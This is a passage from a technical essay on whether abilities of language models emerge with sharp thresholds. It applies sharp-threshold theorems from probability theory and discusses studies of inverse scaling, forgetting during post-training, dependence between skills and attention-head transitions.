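In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from one public leaderboard, many of which are modified or merged versions of a few original networks. Related models share inherited strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent samples. Hardy and colleagues also found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did. Differences in data and training methods could explain this.

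Hardy and colleagues examined individual questions as well as total scores. Some pairs of questions remained related after the researchers accounted for general ability and each question's benchmark. This could mean that models learn some skills in groups, but it could also come from shared wording or answer formats. If the groups stay small, they would widen a threshold without removing it.

For the same reason, we cannot tell from aggregate scores how the elements within a test depend on one another. Scores on two tests could be uncorrelated at a given size even if all the elements within each test shared a cause. Neither test would then measure an ability with a sharp threshold, even though the two abilities were unrelated.

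### What repeated runs would show

The right data would come from training runs that use the same recipe and differ only in the random seed. One could record which skills each network acquired and check whether a network with one skill was more likely to have the others. The factor studies instead compare different models.

Suppose researchers tested the network from each training run for 100 skills, and about half of the networks had each skill. If the skills are acquired independently, the number per network should have a standard deviation of 5. With a shared cause at ρ = 0.25, the standard deviation would be about 21. Ten or twenty runs would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

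A weaker shared cause is harder to detect but can still matter. At ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation for 100 skills is only 6.4 percentage points, yet the earlier table shows that the window cannot get much narrower than 0.45 to 0.55. Testing more skills makes the shared cause easier to detect. With 1,000 skills, the standard deviation would be 1.6 percentage points if skills were independent and 4.3 with the shared cause. Extra test questions cost much less than extra training runs, so researchers could learn a good deal from a modest number of small networks. They would have to test each network more than once, because a problem in a single test session could lower many scores together and look like a shared cause in training.

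The answer might change with scale. Luck in the starting weights could matter less in larger networks. If so, ρ would fall as networks grew, and windows could keep narrowing. Testing this would require repeated runs at each of several sizes. A theory that predicts how ρ changes with size would be more useful to a forecaster than one that assumes it is zero.

Even if repeated runs showed that skills are acquired completely independently, a forecaster who knows only the size of a future model would still be uncertain about the quality of the developer's data and methods. That quality would affect many skills together, so it acts as Z for this forecaster. The ability could therefore have a sharp threshold in density even if its probability given only the model's size rose slowly.

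### When skills compete

Dependence can also be negative. A network has a limited number of parameters, so storing one skill may leave less room for another. Nayak and Varshney's model includes a limit of this kind.

Competition makes the threshold sharper for an ability that depends only on how many elements are present. In the extreme case, all networks of a given size have the same capacity and always fill it. Different runs at that size may acquire different elements, but they all acquire the same number, so "more than half are present" becomes true at exactly the same size each time.

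When an ability depends on particular elements, competition between skills can undermine the argument. Suppose a small network has room for either one large skill or three small ones, and both outcomes are equally likely at w = 1/2. Raising w to 0.6 multiplies each outcome's relative odds by 1.5 for every skill it contains, which is a factor of 1.5 for the large skill and about 3.4 for the three small ones. The chance of having the large skill therefore falls from 50% to 31%, even though having it is a monotone property and w rose equally for every skill.

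Something similar happens in the random-cluster model when q is less than 1. Duminil-Copin notes that some functions never decrease when edges are added, yet their averages do not always rise with the weight. The theorems for positively associated elements don't cover this case.

Hardy and colleagues found that, after accounting for general ability, tuning language models to follow instructions was associated with higher scores on an instruction-following test and lower scores on a test of "soft reasoning" about long stories, such as murder mysteries. They suggest that there may be a trade-off between the two skills. However, the estimate for soft reasoning was much less stable than the one for instruction following, and the comparison is between models that developers tuned differently, so it does not show that a network lacked room for both skills.

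The negative average correlation that Krakauer found among five benchmarks is no evidence of a broader trade-off between skills, because the method alone would produce it. Krakauer subtracted the general factor from the benchmark scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24 across all ten. When all five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, as they did here, the subtraction leaves five numbers that add up to roughly zero for each model. If one is high, the others must on average be low, so the expected mean correlation is −0.25.

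An experiment could test for competition by training networks of several sizes on one task alone and on that task mixed with a second, without reducing the amount of training on the first. If the tasks compete for limited capacity, adding the second should lower performance on the first in small networks and have less effect in large ones. If the two tasks require opposite responses to the same input, some loss of performance on the first should remain at every size.

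## Does further training only ever add abilities?

A network with limited capacity may lose one skill when it learns another. The threshold argument excludes such losses because it assumes that an ability is monotone, so that extra elements never destroy it, and that larger models and longer training raise the density of elements. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. The theorems require the first, and applying them to AI requires the second.

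### Losing elements and losing abilities

Density can rise even while a network loses some of its elements. Suppose further training removes a tenth of the elements a network has and adds three tenths of those it lacks. A density of 0.5 then becomes 0.6. If the gains and losses are independent of one another, the result is statistically the same as a collection drawn at density 0.6 from the start, so a monotone property is more likely than before. Some networks lose the ability, but more gain it. Applying the theorems to AI therefore requires only that training add more elements than it removes.

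The first assumption fails when gaining an element can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a question resembles a famous riddle, but one changed word makes the famous answer wrong. Suppose also that a network answers correctly exactly when it can follow the question and does not know the riddle. If it has the ability to follow the question and knowledge of the riddle independently, each with probability p, it answers correctly with probability p(1 − p). This rises to 25% at p = 0.5 and falls back to zero at p = 1.

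Now suppose that a network with 20 further elements notices the changed word and ignores the famous answer. The chance of a correct answer becomes

p(1 − p + p²¹)

This is 25% at p = 0.5, 16% at 0.85, 37% at 0.95 and 100% at 1. Knowing more helps at first, then hurts, then helps again.

Changes can still be sudden when some elements are harmful. With a million independent elements, each present with probability p, the property "between a third and two thirds are present" appears within a narrow window near p = 1/3 and disappears within another near p = 2/3. Without monotonicity, an ability can likewise appear suddenly, but further training may remove it.

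### How much harm a sharp threshold can tolerate

The slope formula suggests that a little harm should not matter much. Lifshitz (2018) turned this idea into a theorem in *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems*. Suppose we draw a random collection at density q, then add missing elements at random until the density is p. If a monotone property holds before this step, it also holds after it. Lifshitz calls a property almost monotone if the chance that it holds before the step and fails after it is less than a small number δ.

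The theorem uses a tolerance ε, such as 0.1, and two densities q and p that are more than ε apart and not within ε of 0 or 1. Lifshitz proved that if δ is small enough, an almost monotone property has a probability below ε at density q or above 1 − ε at density p. The required δ depends on ε but not on the number of elements. Instead of symmetry, the theorem requires only that fixing the states of any group of up to 1/δ elements changes the property's probability at density q by less than δ. Every symmetric property with enough elements meets this condition.

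Lifshitz gives no value for δ and notes that Friedgut and Kalai's theorem gives better numerical bounds. Their theorem bounds the width of the threshold window by C/log n, while the new theorem gives no such bound. The new theorem also doesn't cover densities close to zero, where most random-graph thresholds occur.

An inequality of Borell's, which the proof uses, shows roughly how small δ must be. Suppose a symmetric property of very many elements has a probability of 50% at both density 0.4 and density 0.6. Then adding elements to go from 0.4 to 0.6 must turn the property from true to false in at least 13% of cases. If the loss rate is lower than that, the probability cannot stay at 50%. But even a loss rate of about 1 in 400 allows a slow rise, from 20% at 0.4 to 80% at 0.6, however large the system is. An ability that extra elements destroy in a few cases out of a hundred may still have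 a sharp threshold, but the theorem cannot guarantee a narrow one.

Another of Lifshitz's theorems drops the condition on small groups of elements. It shows that if an almost monotone property rises slowly, it must be close to a monotone rule involving only a limited number of elements. So even with a little harm, a few dominant elements are the only explanation for a coarse threshold at moderate densities, as they are for monotone properties.

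### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling occurs when larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with results published in 2023, identified 11 such tasks. According to *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), the causes included strong expectations from the training text, imitation of unwanted patterns and misleading details in the question. The altered riddle combines several of these causes.

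Also in 2023, Jason Wei and other researchers extended the comparison to larger models and found that many of the falling curves turned upward again. A single worked example or an instruction to reason step by step prevented some of the failures. The riddle model produces the same U-shape when a network needs many elements to detect the trap. However, a U-shaped average can also come from a change in the share of training runs that succeed.

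The contest looked for tasks that would show inverse scaling. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for it in ordinary tests by giving 31 models 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion on 115 of the problems, with an average accuracy of 66.1% compared with 41.5% for the large models. The large models did better on 715 problems.

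Hakim selected the 115 problems because the small models had done better on them, then measured the gap using the same answers. Some problems will have entered the list by luck, so the measured gap is probably larger than the real one. A fairer test would use half of the models to choose the problems and the other half to measure the gap.

Saxena and colleagues compared models on whole topics instead of single problems. They gave 29,386 questions, most of them about images, to 19 models from four families. They counted a reversal when the smaller model of a pair was ahead by at least five on a topic with at least 20 questions. Reversals occurred in 326 of 9,768 comparisons (3.3%) where the larger model had at least twice as many parameters. They occurred in 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%) between the smallest and largest models in the three families that had more than two sizes.

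Luck explains some of these reversals. If two equally good models disagree on ten questions, the smaller one will be right on at least eight about 5% of the time. But luck is a poor explanation for the largest gaps. On questions about which piece completes a jigsaw, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was right 84% of the time and one with 32 billion only 62%. Thirteen topics also showed reversals in at least three of the four families.

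Developers train each model size separately and may change the data or the design, so a larger model is not simply a smaller one with elements added. Saxena and colleagues therefore do not attribute the reversals to size alone. Their results show that, on a given topic, the next model up can usually do whatever the last one could, but not always.

### When the score decides the direction

Forecasting is a clearer case of an element that does harm. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast how simulated civilisations in a strategy game would develop. Each forecast gave a range of possible values with probabilities, and the researchers scored the whole range. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and the quality of its forecasts was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended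 to do worse. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of score treat large errors. Suppose two models forecast a number that turns out to be 100. One gave it a 90% chance of staying below 1,000, and the other a 90% chance of staying below 10,000. The two forecasts would score about the same on a question about whether the number will exceed 50. A rule that scores the whole range penalizes the second model's 90% figure 11 times as much as the first's.

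Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to growth that speeds up and then stops. They simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention, and showed the models only the growth phase. More capable models recognised the exponential trend and projected it forward, and the correlation was −0.62. When growth was linear but ended in a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. Recognising exponential growth therefore improves forecasts only while the growth lasts, and makes them worse once it stops.

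Merrill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after training to follow instructions. They found that larger size and further training each made the longest epidemic forecasts worse. In real data on measles, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 16 and 20 weeks ahead. Whether forecasting ability grows with scale therefore depends on how far ahead the forecast is and how it is scored, so an argument that assumes monotonicity has to specify both.

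### What post-training takes away

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions, reason at length or specialise. This post-training allows a closer comparison than model size does, because the same network can be tested before and after it. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 combinations of models and training methods question by question. An average score would hide the loss of some correct answers if the model gained as many others.

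They also subtracted the changes that guessing alone would produce. On a four-option test where accuracy is 80% before further training and 70% after, guessing turns about 2% of the answers from right to wrong. The table gives the corrected figures as shares of all questions.

| Model and further training | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
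| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning training (QwQ) | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more mathematical text | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| OpenMath2 8B, mathematical reasoning | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| INTELLECT-2 32B, reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Harmon and colleagues suspect that INTELLECT-2's training hardly changed the model, so its row roughly shows how many answers change between two tests of the same network. Most of the other losses are well above that level. With the same correction, Llama 3.1 8B could answer 54.5% of the questions before instruction tuning, and afterward it could no longer answer about a fifth of those.

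The balance of gains and losses differed by subject. In mathematics, the tuned Llama model lost 7.3% of the questions and gained 19.3%. In culture, a category made up of tests on sports and film recommendations, it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. If elements are pieces of knowledge, their density seems to have risen for mathematics and fallen for culture, so a single density p cannot describe both.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured more than whether answers were correct. They trained seven models that already followed instructions on legal or medical material, using two methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, while preference optimization teaches it to favour the better of two answers. In a controlled comparison, scores fell by an average of 12.7% of their original value after instruction fine-tuning and by 2.7% after preference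 optimization.

Instruction fine-tuning on legal material affected some capabilities much more than others. For the Llama models, scores fell by 4.3% for factual knowledge and basic skills, 13.5% for following instructions, and 16.6% for keeping track of a conversation. Performance in other languages fell by as much as 29.4%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Thede and colleagues also count changes such as shorter answers as forgetting, so their averages partly measure new habits. The declines in multilingual performance and in following a conversation are harder to dismiss, because most users would call these abilities. When instruction fine-tuning was followed by preference optimization, the Llama models' loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, so either the skill had survived fine-tuning or preference optimization taught it again.

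### Is the skill gone or only hidden?

A network's score can fall because it has lost the elements of an ability, or because it still has them but does something else instead. Harmon and colleagues found signs of the second cause. Models trained on computer code sometimes answered general questions with a program that contained the answer, which the automatic marking could miss. These models seemed to forget much more when given only an instruction than when first shown a few worked examples.

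To test whether long answers caused the large models' failures on the 115 problems, Hakim told four models with 32 to 405 billion parameters and three with 2 to 3 billion to keep their answers short, with a limit of 50 words in mathematics. The larger models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points and the smaller models' fell by 3.1, which cut the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8. The larger models overtook the smaller ones on the mathematics problems and one set of science problems, but the gap did not shrink on a reading test that requires combining several sentences.

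Brevity may explain only part of the gain. Hakim had chosen problems on which large models did badly, so almost any new prompt might have raised their scores. A reworded prompt with no word limit would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. Still, the gain shows that the larger models could solve many of the problems they had failed.

In the image study, telling the models to reason step by step helped the larger ones recover 43.5% of the questions they had lost to smaller ones. About a quarter of the 375 reversals remained, counting pairs of all sizes. The gap narrowed partly because smaller models did worse when they reasoned aloud, so hidden ability in the larger models does not explain all of the change.

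Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran a more direct test with small transformers that predict chess moves. They measured how well a network responds to check by dividing the probability it gives to legal escapes by the total it gives to legal escapes and moves that leave the king under attack. They made some networks unlearn this skill by gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to make the correct moves less likely. Then they resumed ordinary training but gave the networks no feedback on their moves in check.

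Within 12 training steps, the share rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 in the networks that had unlearned the skill. Under the same training, it changed by less than 0.03 in networks that had never had feedback on these positions. The resumed training taught nothing directly about check, so most of the mechanism must have survived the unlearning. In terms of the threshold argument, the networks had lost the ability but kept most of its elements.

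Gradient ascent is meant to suppress a skill, and ordinary forgetting may work differently. Marosi and Antal also removed the skill by no longer giving the networks feedback on moves in check, which is closer to what happens in post-training. Across all the removal methods, networks that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training to learn it as networks that had lost it, starting from the same score. The advantage was smaller or absent in some tests on web text. For at least some skills, then, a score understates what a network retains.

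### When forgetting is real

Some forgetting does remove elements. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a network of 6 million parameters on a mixture of English and Spanish, using 17,000 tokens per parameter. They estimate that a network can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or about 1.5 to 3 megabytes for this one. Its capacity was nearly full, and further training on Spanish improved its Spanish only by making its English worse.

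A network of the same kind trained on only 20 tokens per parameter had spare capacity. It could improve its Spanish without losing English, provided that the training also penalised changes in its predictions on earlier text. The network could generate this text itself, so the text did not have to be stored. In a simpler experiment, a network learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another. It lost each earlier task with ordinary training, but kept them all when it practised on examples it had generated itself.

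The method also worked on a commercial model, Llama 3.2 1B, which Marek and colleagues taught to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary training lowered the model's scores on three tests of general knowledge, and practice on self-generated text almost eliminated the drop. Whether density falls for older skills therefore depends partly on the training method and on how full the network is. Among networks with the same initial loss, the larger ones forgot less. Developers train some small models for a very long time because small models are cheap to run, and these are the most likely to lose elements.

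### How good is the approximation?

Monotonicity is a good approximation for broad abilities across large differences in scale, where smaller models were clearly ahead in only 1.4% of the comparisons. It is less reliable between neighbouring sizes and for single questions. In post-training, it often holds for the skills developers are trying to improve, but other skills can decline substantially.

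Whether training only adds abilities also depends on how an ability is defined. If an ability is whatever a network can do under the best of several prompts, a habit of writing long answers or adding code does little harm, and monotonicity is more plausible. If it is what the network does with an ordinary prompt, every new habit is an element that might destroy the ability. The first definition suits forecasting what someone could get a future model to do, and the second suits forecasting how reliably the model will work for its users.

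The rate at which a model loses correct answers also differs from the rate at which it loses abilities. If an ability is defined by a pass mark on a thousand questions, a model that has the ability keeps it after losing 50 correct answers and gaining 100 others. Lifshitz's tolerance applies to the pass mark, and nobody has measured how often added elements push a network back below such a mark. The post-training figures alone therefore cannot show whether language models stay within that tolerance.

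When post-training lowers the density of the elements that a monotone ability needs, an ability with a sharp threshold can disappear over the same narrow range of density in which it appeared. In the Llama model's tests, a developer who looked only at the overall figures of 10.8% lost and 11.4% gained would have missed the large decline in one category.

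## Are the parts of an ability interchangeable?

An overall score gives every answer the same weight, so it cannot show whether a few elements matter more than the rest. Friedgut and Kalai assume symmetry, which gives all elements the same influence, so no small group can decide the outcome.

Suppose instead that an ability needs three particular elements and no others. At density p, its probability is p³, which rises from 10% at p = 0.46 to 90% at p = 0.97. Adding a billion other elements to the network would not narrow this range, because none of them has any influence. At p = 0.79, where the ability has a probability of 1/2, each of the three elements has an influence of 63%, compared with about 8% for each voter in the majority vote among 101 people.

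An ability that needs a hundred particular elements has a much narrower window, from 0.977 to 0.999, even though those elements are also not interchangeable with the network's other elements. Asymmetry therefore makes a window wide only when it leaves a few elements with much of the influence.

### Common skills and rare ones

Readers of English have to follow pronouns on almost every page but rarely need to read chess notation. If networks learn common skills sooner, no single density p describes all the elements at a given stage of training.

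In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat tested this with 64 equally difficult tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of two particular bits in a string. The tasks differed only in how often they appeared. The network learned the frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. In their approximate theory of training, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that require it. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) similarly proposes that networks learn skills in stages because the parameters useful for a frequent skill change much faster than those useful for a rare one.

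Arora and Goyal handle unequal frequencies by replacing a common skill with many identical copies, all equally frequent. This works for their counting argument, but it would create a new problem in a threshold argument, because all copies of a skill share the same competence and so are not independent.

We can calculate how much unequal frequencies matter. Suppose an ability needs every element on a list, and the probability that an element with frequency f is still missing after an amount T of training text is exp(−fT).

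| Elements the ability needs | Growth in training text that takes it from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 10, equally common | 2.9-fold |
| 10, one of them 100 times rarer than the others | 22-fold |
| 1,000, equally common | 1.5-fold |
| 1,000, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank | 1.6-fold |

One very rare element widens the window greatly, because the timing of the ability then depends on that element alone. In the last row, the most common element is a thousand times as frequent as the rarest, yet the window is hardly wider than when all elements are equally frequent. This is because half of the elements in that row are within a factor of two of the rarest, so no single element determines when the ability appears.

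### Skills that build on other skills

Some skills also depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a network that had to learn the parity of each of two separate pairs of bits and of all four bits together. The network began to learn the four-bit parity only after it had mastered both two-bit parities.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a stronger effect with longer strings. They trained 40 networks on four separate four-bit parities and on the parity of all 16 bits, and 27 of the networks learned the 16-bit task within two billion examples. None of 40 networks learned it when the training data left out the four smaller tasks. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks show effects as strong.

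Language models show a looser version of the same pattern. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tested saved copies of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks. Of these, 38 chained two simpler tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, a model passed the combined task no earlier than either component. It passed the combined task before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3, so the components are not strict requirements.

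Liu and colleagues also compared the order in which different models passed the tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, even though the models came from four families with different training data. If the skills were interchangeable and had the same density, they would appear in a random order in each model, and the average correlation would be near zero. The agreement held only when the pass mark was a fixed accuracy, not a fraction of each model's best score.

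A prerequisite that many skills share can have much of the influence. Minniti and colleagues built 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. Suppose a test contains very many such tasks, passing requires solving more than half of them, and the network has each parity independently with probability p. Below p = 1/2, the network fails because it lacks too many of the separate parities. Above 1/2, it passes exactly when it has the shared parity. The probability of passing therefore jumps from 0 to 1/2 at p = 1/2 and then equals p, so it reaches 90% only at p = 0.9.

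The common parity would do no such harm if the network learned it long before the others, which is plausible because more examples need it. But in the task whose learning curve Minniti and colleagues highlight, the network learned the common parity last. The order can also depend on the data. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues varied how often the network saw simple tasks and the more complex tasks that build on them. The network learned the simple tasks first when the two kinds were almost equally frequent, but it learned most of the complex tasks first when those were five times as frequent, apparently without building on the simple ones.

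### How much influence is too much?

Symmetry is only one way to spread influence across the elements. Russo's principle, which Grimmett (2016) describes in *The work of Lucio Russo on percolation*, requires only that no element have much influence at any density.

*On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) gives a more exact criterion, based on the Shapley value, a measure of power from voting theory. If elements are added one at a time in random order, an element's Shapley value is the probability that the property appears when that element is added. This equals the element's influence averaged over all densities from 0 to 1, and the values add up to 1. When an ability needs three particular elements, it appears when the last of them is added. Each is equally likely to be last, so each has a value of 1/3. The common parity in the test above has a value of 1/2.

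Kalai had already shown that, for properties with a probability of 1/2 at p = 1/2, the window's width shrinks to zero exactly when the largest Shapley value does. Kalai and Lifshitz proved that if no Shapley value exceeds t, the width is at most a constant divided by log(1/t). They also proved that every wide window has a small set of elements such that, at each density in the window, at least one of them has a large influence. The bounds on the set's size and on the influence depend on the window's width but not on the total number of elements.

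The average over densities matters because an element can be powerful at one density without widening the window much. In an example from Kalai and Lifshitz, the majority wins an election among n voters unless the margin is below n^(2/3) votes, in which case one voter, the judge, decides alone. With a million voters, the limit is 10,000 votes, and the judge decides almost every election at p = 1/2. When p is clearly below 0.495 or above 0.505, the margin is nearly always above the limit and the judge doesn't decide, so the window is only about 0.01 wide.

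This criterion concerns the absolute width of the window. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (Hatami, 2010) points out that when p is very small, a property can have a low relative steepness even though no single element has much influence. For example, in a random graph with a thousand nodes, a given edge has an influence of about 0.1% on whether there is a triangle, but the threshold is still coarse. At such densities, we need Bourgain's stronger condition, that no small group of elements makes much difference.

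Kalai and Safra's rule of thumb in *Threshold Phenomena and Influences* is that a threshold will be sharp unless there is a good reason for it not to be. For language models, small influences are most plausible when the ability is defined as passing a broad test, such as answering 80% of several thousand varied questions correctly, and the network already has the skills that all the questions share. They are least plausible for a narrow ability that depends on a single mechanism.

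If a network acquires a mechanism all at once, the mechanism is one element in the threshold argument, even if it occupies a hundred neurons. Networks do store skills across many neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two groups of parity tasks and then removed the neurons that seemed to matter least to one task. Performance on that task usually fell quickly, and the two groups often shared neurons, though the amount of overlap varied with the seed. These results do not show that the skill consists of many elements, or that influence is spread out among them.

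### Abilities that depend on a few attention heads

A transformer's attention is divided among units called heads. Each head computes how strongly every token draws on each earlier one, and these weights form the head's attention pattern. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues examined how these patterns relate to new abilities in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs of each size, with different seeds, and 154 saved copies of the model from each run.

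In one test, a model had to finish the second copy of a string it had just read. The ability counted as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never reached this point, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models reached it earlier on average, but runs of the same size reached it at different times. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000 training steps, copies were saved 1,000 steps apart. The jump did not come from all-or-nothing scoring, because probability is a continuous measure.

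Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first saved copy that had the ability with the one just before it. For each head, they replaced the earlier copy's attention pattern on the test prompt with the later copy's and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects recovered most of the ability. Results were similar for repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people receives an object. No single head was enough; completing the copied string, for example, required one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the token to copy.

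The transplants show that the earlier network could use the right patterns once it had them. They are weaker evidence that learning those patterns was an elementary step, because a pattern can contain results that other parts of the later network have computed. In the test with two people, one head's pattern shifted from "John" to "Mary", the correct answer, so transplanting it largely supplies the answer. Sixteen heads are also not a negligible share of the candidates, which numbered roughly 120 to 270 in the models with 410 million parameters, after the researchers excluded heads that were merely shifting attention to the first token. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were simple.

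If an ability does depend on so few patterns, the theorems do not predict a sharp threshold for it, even when the heads are interchangeable. Suppose copying needs at least one head with each of two patterns, and any of a large number of heads can learn either pattern. This property is symmetric, but to take its probability from 10% to 90%, the average number of heads with each pattern must rise from 0.38 to 2.97, almost eightfold, whatever the total number of heads. If the ability needed 16 different patterns, the average would still have to rise 2.5-fold. The threshold is coarse in both cases, which fits the observation that runs of the same size gained the ability at different times.

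### Why these abilities still appear suddenly

There is no list of correct attention patterns for natural text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task with a known correct pattern. A one-layer transformer with eight heads read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit was the parity of three input bits, whose positions stayed fixed throughout a training run.

The total loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network suddenly learned one of the output bits. In the case examined most closely, two heads spread their attention almost evenly over the input at training step 2,500, and by step 3,000 they had jointly concentrated it on the three relevant bits. All 16 output bits were equally frequent and equally complex, and none was a prerequisite for another. The order in which the network learned them varied from seed to seed, as one would expect of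 interchangeable skills. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found a stable order in language models.

The delay came from finding the relevant bits, not from computing their parity or from a shortage of data. There are only 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and a wrong choice gives the right parity on half of all examples by chance. Twenty examples are therefore almost always enough to rule out every wrong choice, and the network had seen thousands of them. When the researchers added a bias that steered every head towards the relevant bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

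Parity is hard to learn because knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer. A simplified calculation shows why learning then speeds up abruptly. Suppose a network uses each relevant bit with some strength, and training raises each strength at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three strengths start at 0.01, they take 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 9 more to reach 1. If they start at 0.02, the whole process takes about half as long, so small differences in the starting weights can change the timing considerably.

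If attention to each relevant input bit counts as an element, each output bit resembles the ability that needs three particular elements. The probability of having all three is p³, which rises gradually, only if the elements arrive independently. In the trained network they arrived together, because each became useful only when the others were present. A lack of symmetry is therefore not evidence that an ability will appear smoothly. An abrupt gain during training is not evidence of a random-graph threshold either, because the parity network made such gains without accumulating facts that had to connect.

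A further experiment changed how abrupt the learning was without changing the pattern the network needed. The network had to predict a row of cells in which each cell's value depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered attention towards the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length.

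## How wide is the transition in a model of finite size?

Even an ability that met every assumption of the theorems would emerge over a range of densities. Under the theorems, this range narrows as the number of elements, n, grows, but n is finite in any real network. How sudden the ability looks depends on the width of the range at that n and on how much more computing power a developer needs to cross it.

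### What a given number of elements guarantees

Friedgut and Kalai bound the width of the window by a constant divided by ln n, where n is the number of elements. If the constant were 1, the window would be at most 0.11 wide for ten thousand elements and 0.07 for a million, which is fairly narrow.

Rossignol followed the steps of Friedgut and Kalai's proof and could get the constant in their bound no lower than about 15 for a window from 10% to 90%. With that constant, the bound is wider than the whole range of densities until n, the number of elements, passes 5 million. Rossignol's own proof lowers the constant to ln 9, or about 2.2, but only for extremely large n, because the correction terms still matter at smaller sizes. It guarantees a window no wider than 0.68 for ten thousand elements and 0.42 for a million.

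Rossignol mentions a standard example of a symmetric property whose window shrinks as slowly as 1/ln n. In this example, called "tribes", the elements are divided into equal groups, and the property holds if at least one group is complete. With a million elements in groups of 16, the probability that at least one group is complete rises from 10% at p = 0.44 to 90% at p = 0.53. An ability would behave like this if a network could learn it by any one of many separate routes, each requiring its own set of elements.

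The table compares the width of this window with the guarantee and with the width for a simple majority. The groups have 10 elements in the first row, 16 in the second and 25 in the third, which keeps the critical density near 1/2.

| Number of elements | 1/ln n | Rossignol's guarantee | At least one complete group | More than half present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.013 |
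| 1 million | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.0013 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.00004 |

The elements are interchangeable in both examples, but with a million elements, one window is about 70 times as wide as the other. To estimate the width for a network, we would therefore need to know both n and how the ability depends on the network's elements.

### Connecting a million nodes

The critical density for connectedness is tiny, so we should measure the rise in density relative to it. We can calculate this relative rise accurately enough to see how much a large system differs from an infinite one.

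Write the density as p = (ln n + x)/n, where n is now the number of nodes. A given node has no edges with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), which is close to exp(−pn), or exp(−x)/n. The graph therefore has exp(−x) isolated nodes on average. Their number nearly follows the Poisson distribution, so the chance that there are none is

exp(−exp(−x))

A large graph near this density is almost always connected if it has no isolated nodes, so this is also the chance that the graph is connected. The chance is 10% when exp(−x) is 2.30, so x = −0.83, and 90% when exp(−x) is 0.105, so x = 2.25.

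For a million nodes, ln n is 13.82. The average number of edges per node has to rise from 12.98 to 16.07. This takes the total from 6.5 million edges to 8.0 million, an increase of about 24%.

| Nodes | Edges per node at 10% | Edges per node at 90% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 6.1 | 9.2 | 51% |
| A million | 13.0 | 16.1 | 24% |
| A billion | 19.9 | 23.0 | 16% |
| A trillion | 26.8 | 29.9 | 12% |

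The required increase in density is roughly 3.1/ln n, where n is the number of nodes, so halving it means squaring n. As in Duminil-Copin's lectures, the elements in this example are the possible edges, not the nodes, and a million nodes have about 500 billion possible edges. A graph with a million possible edges has about 1,400 nodes, and its density has to rise by 48%. A mathematically sharp threshold can therefore still have a wide gap between "rarely" and "usually" at any size one could build.

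### From density to computing power

Developers decide how much compute to buy, and density depends on compute in some unknown way. If density grows as compute to the power a, a developer has to multiply compute by g^(1/a) to multiply density by g.

| Property | Rise in density from 10% to 90% | Compute needed if a = 0.5 | Compute needed if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
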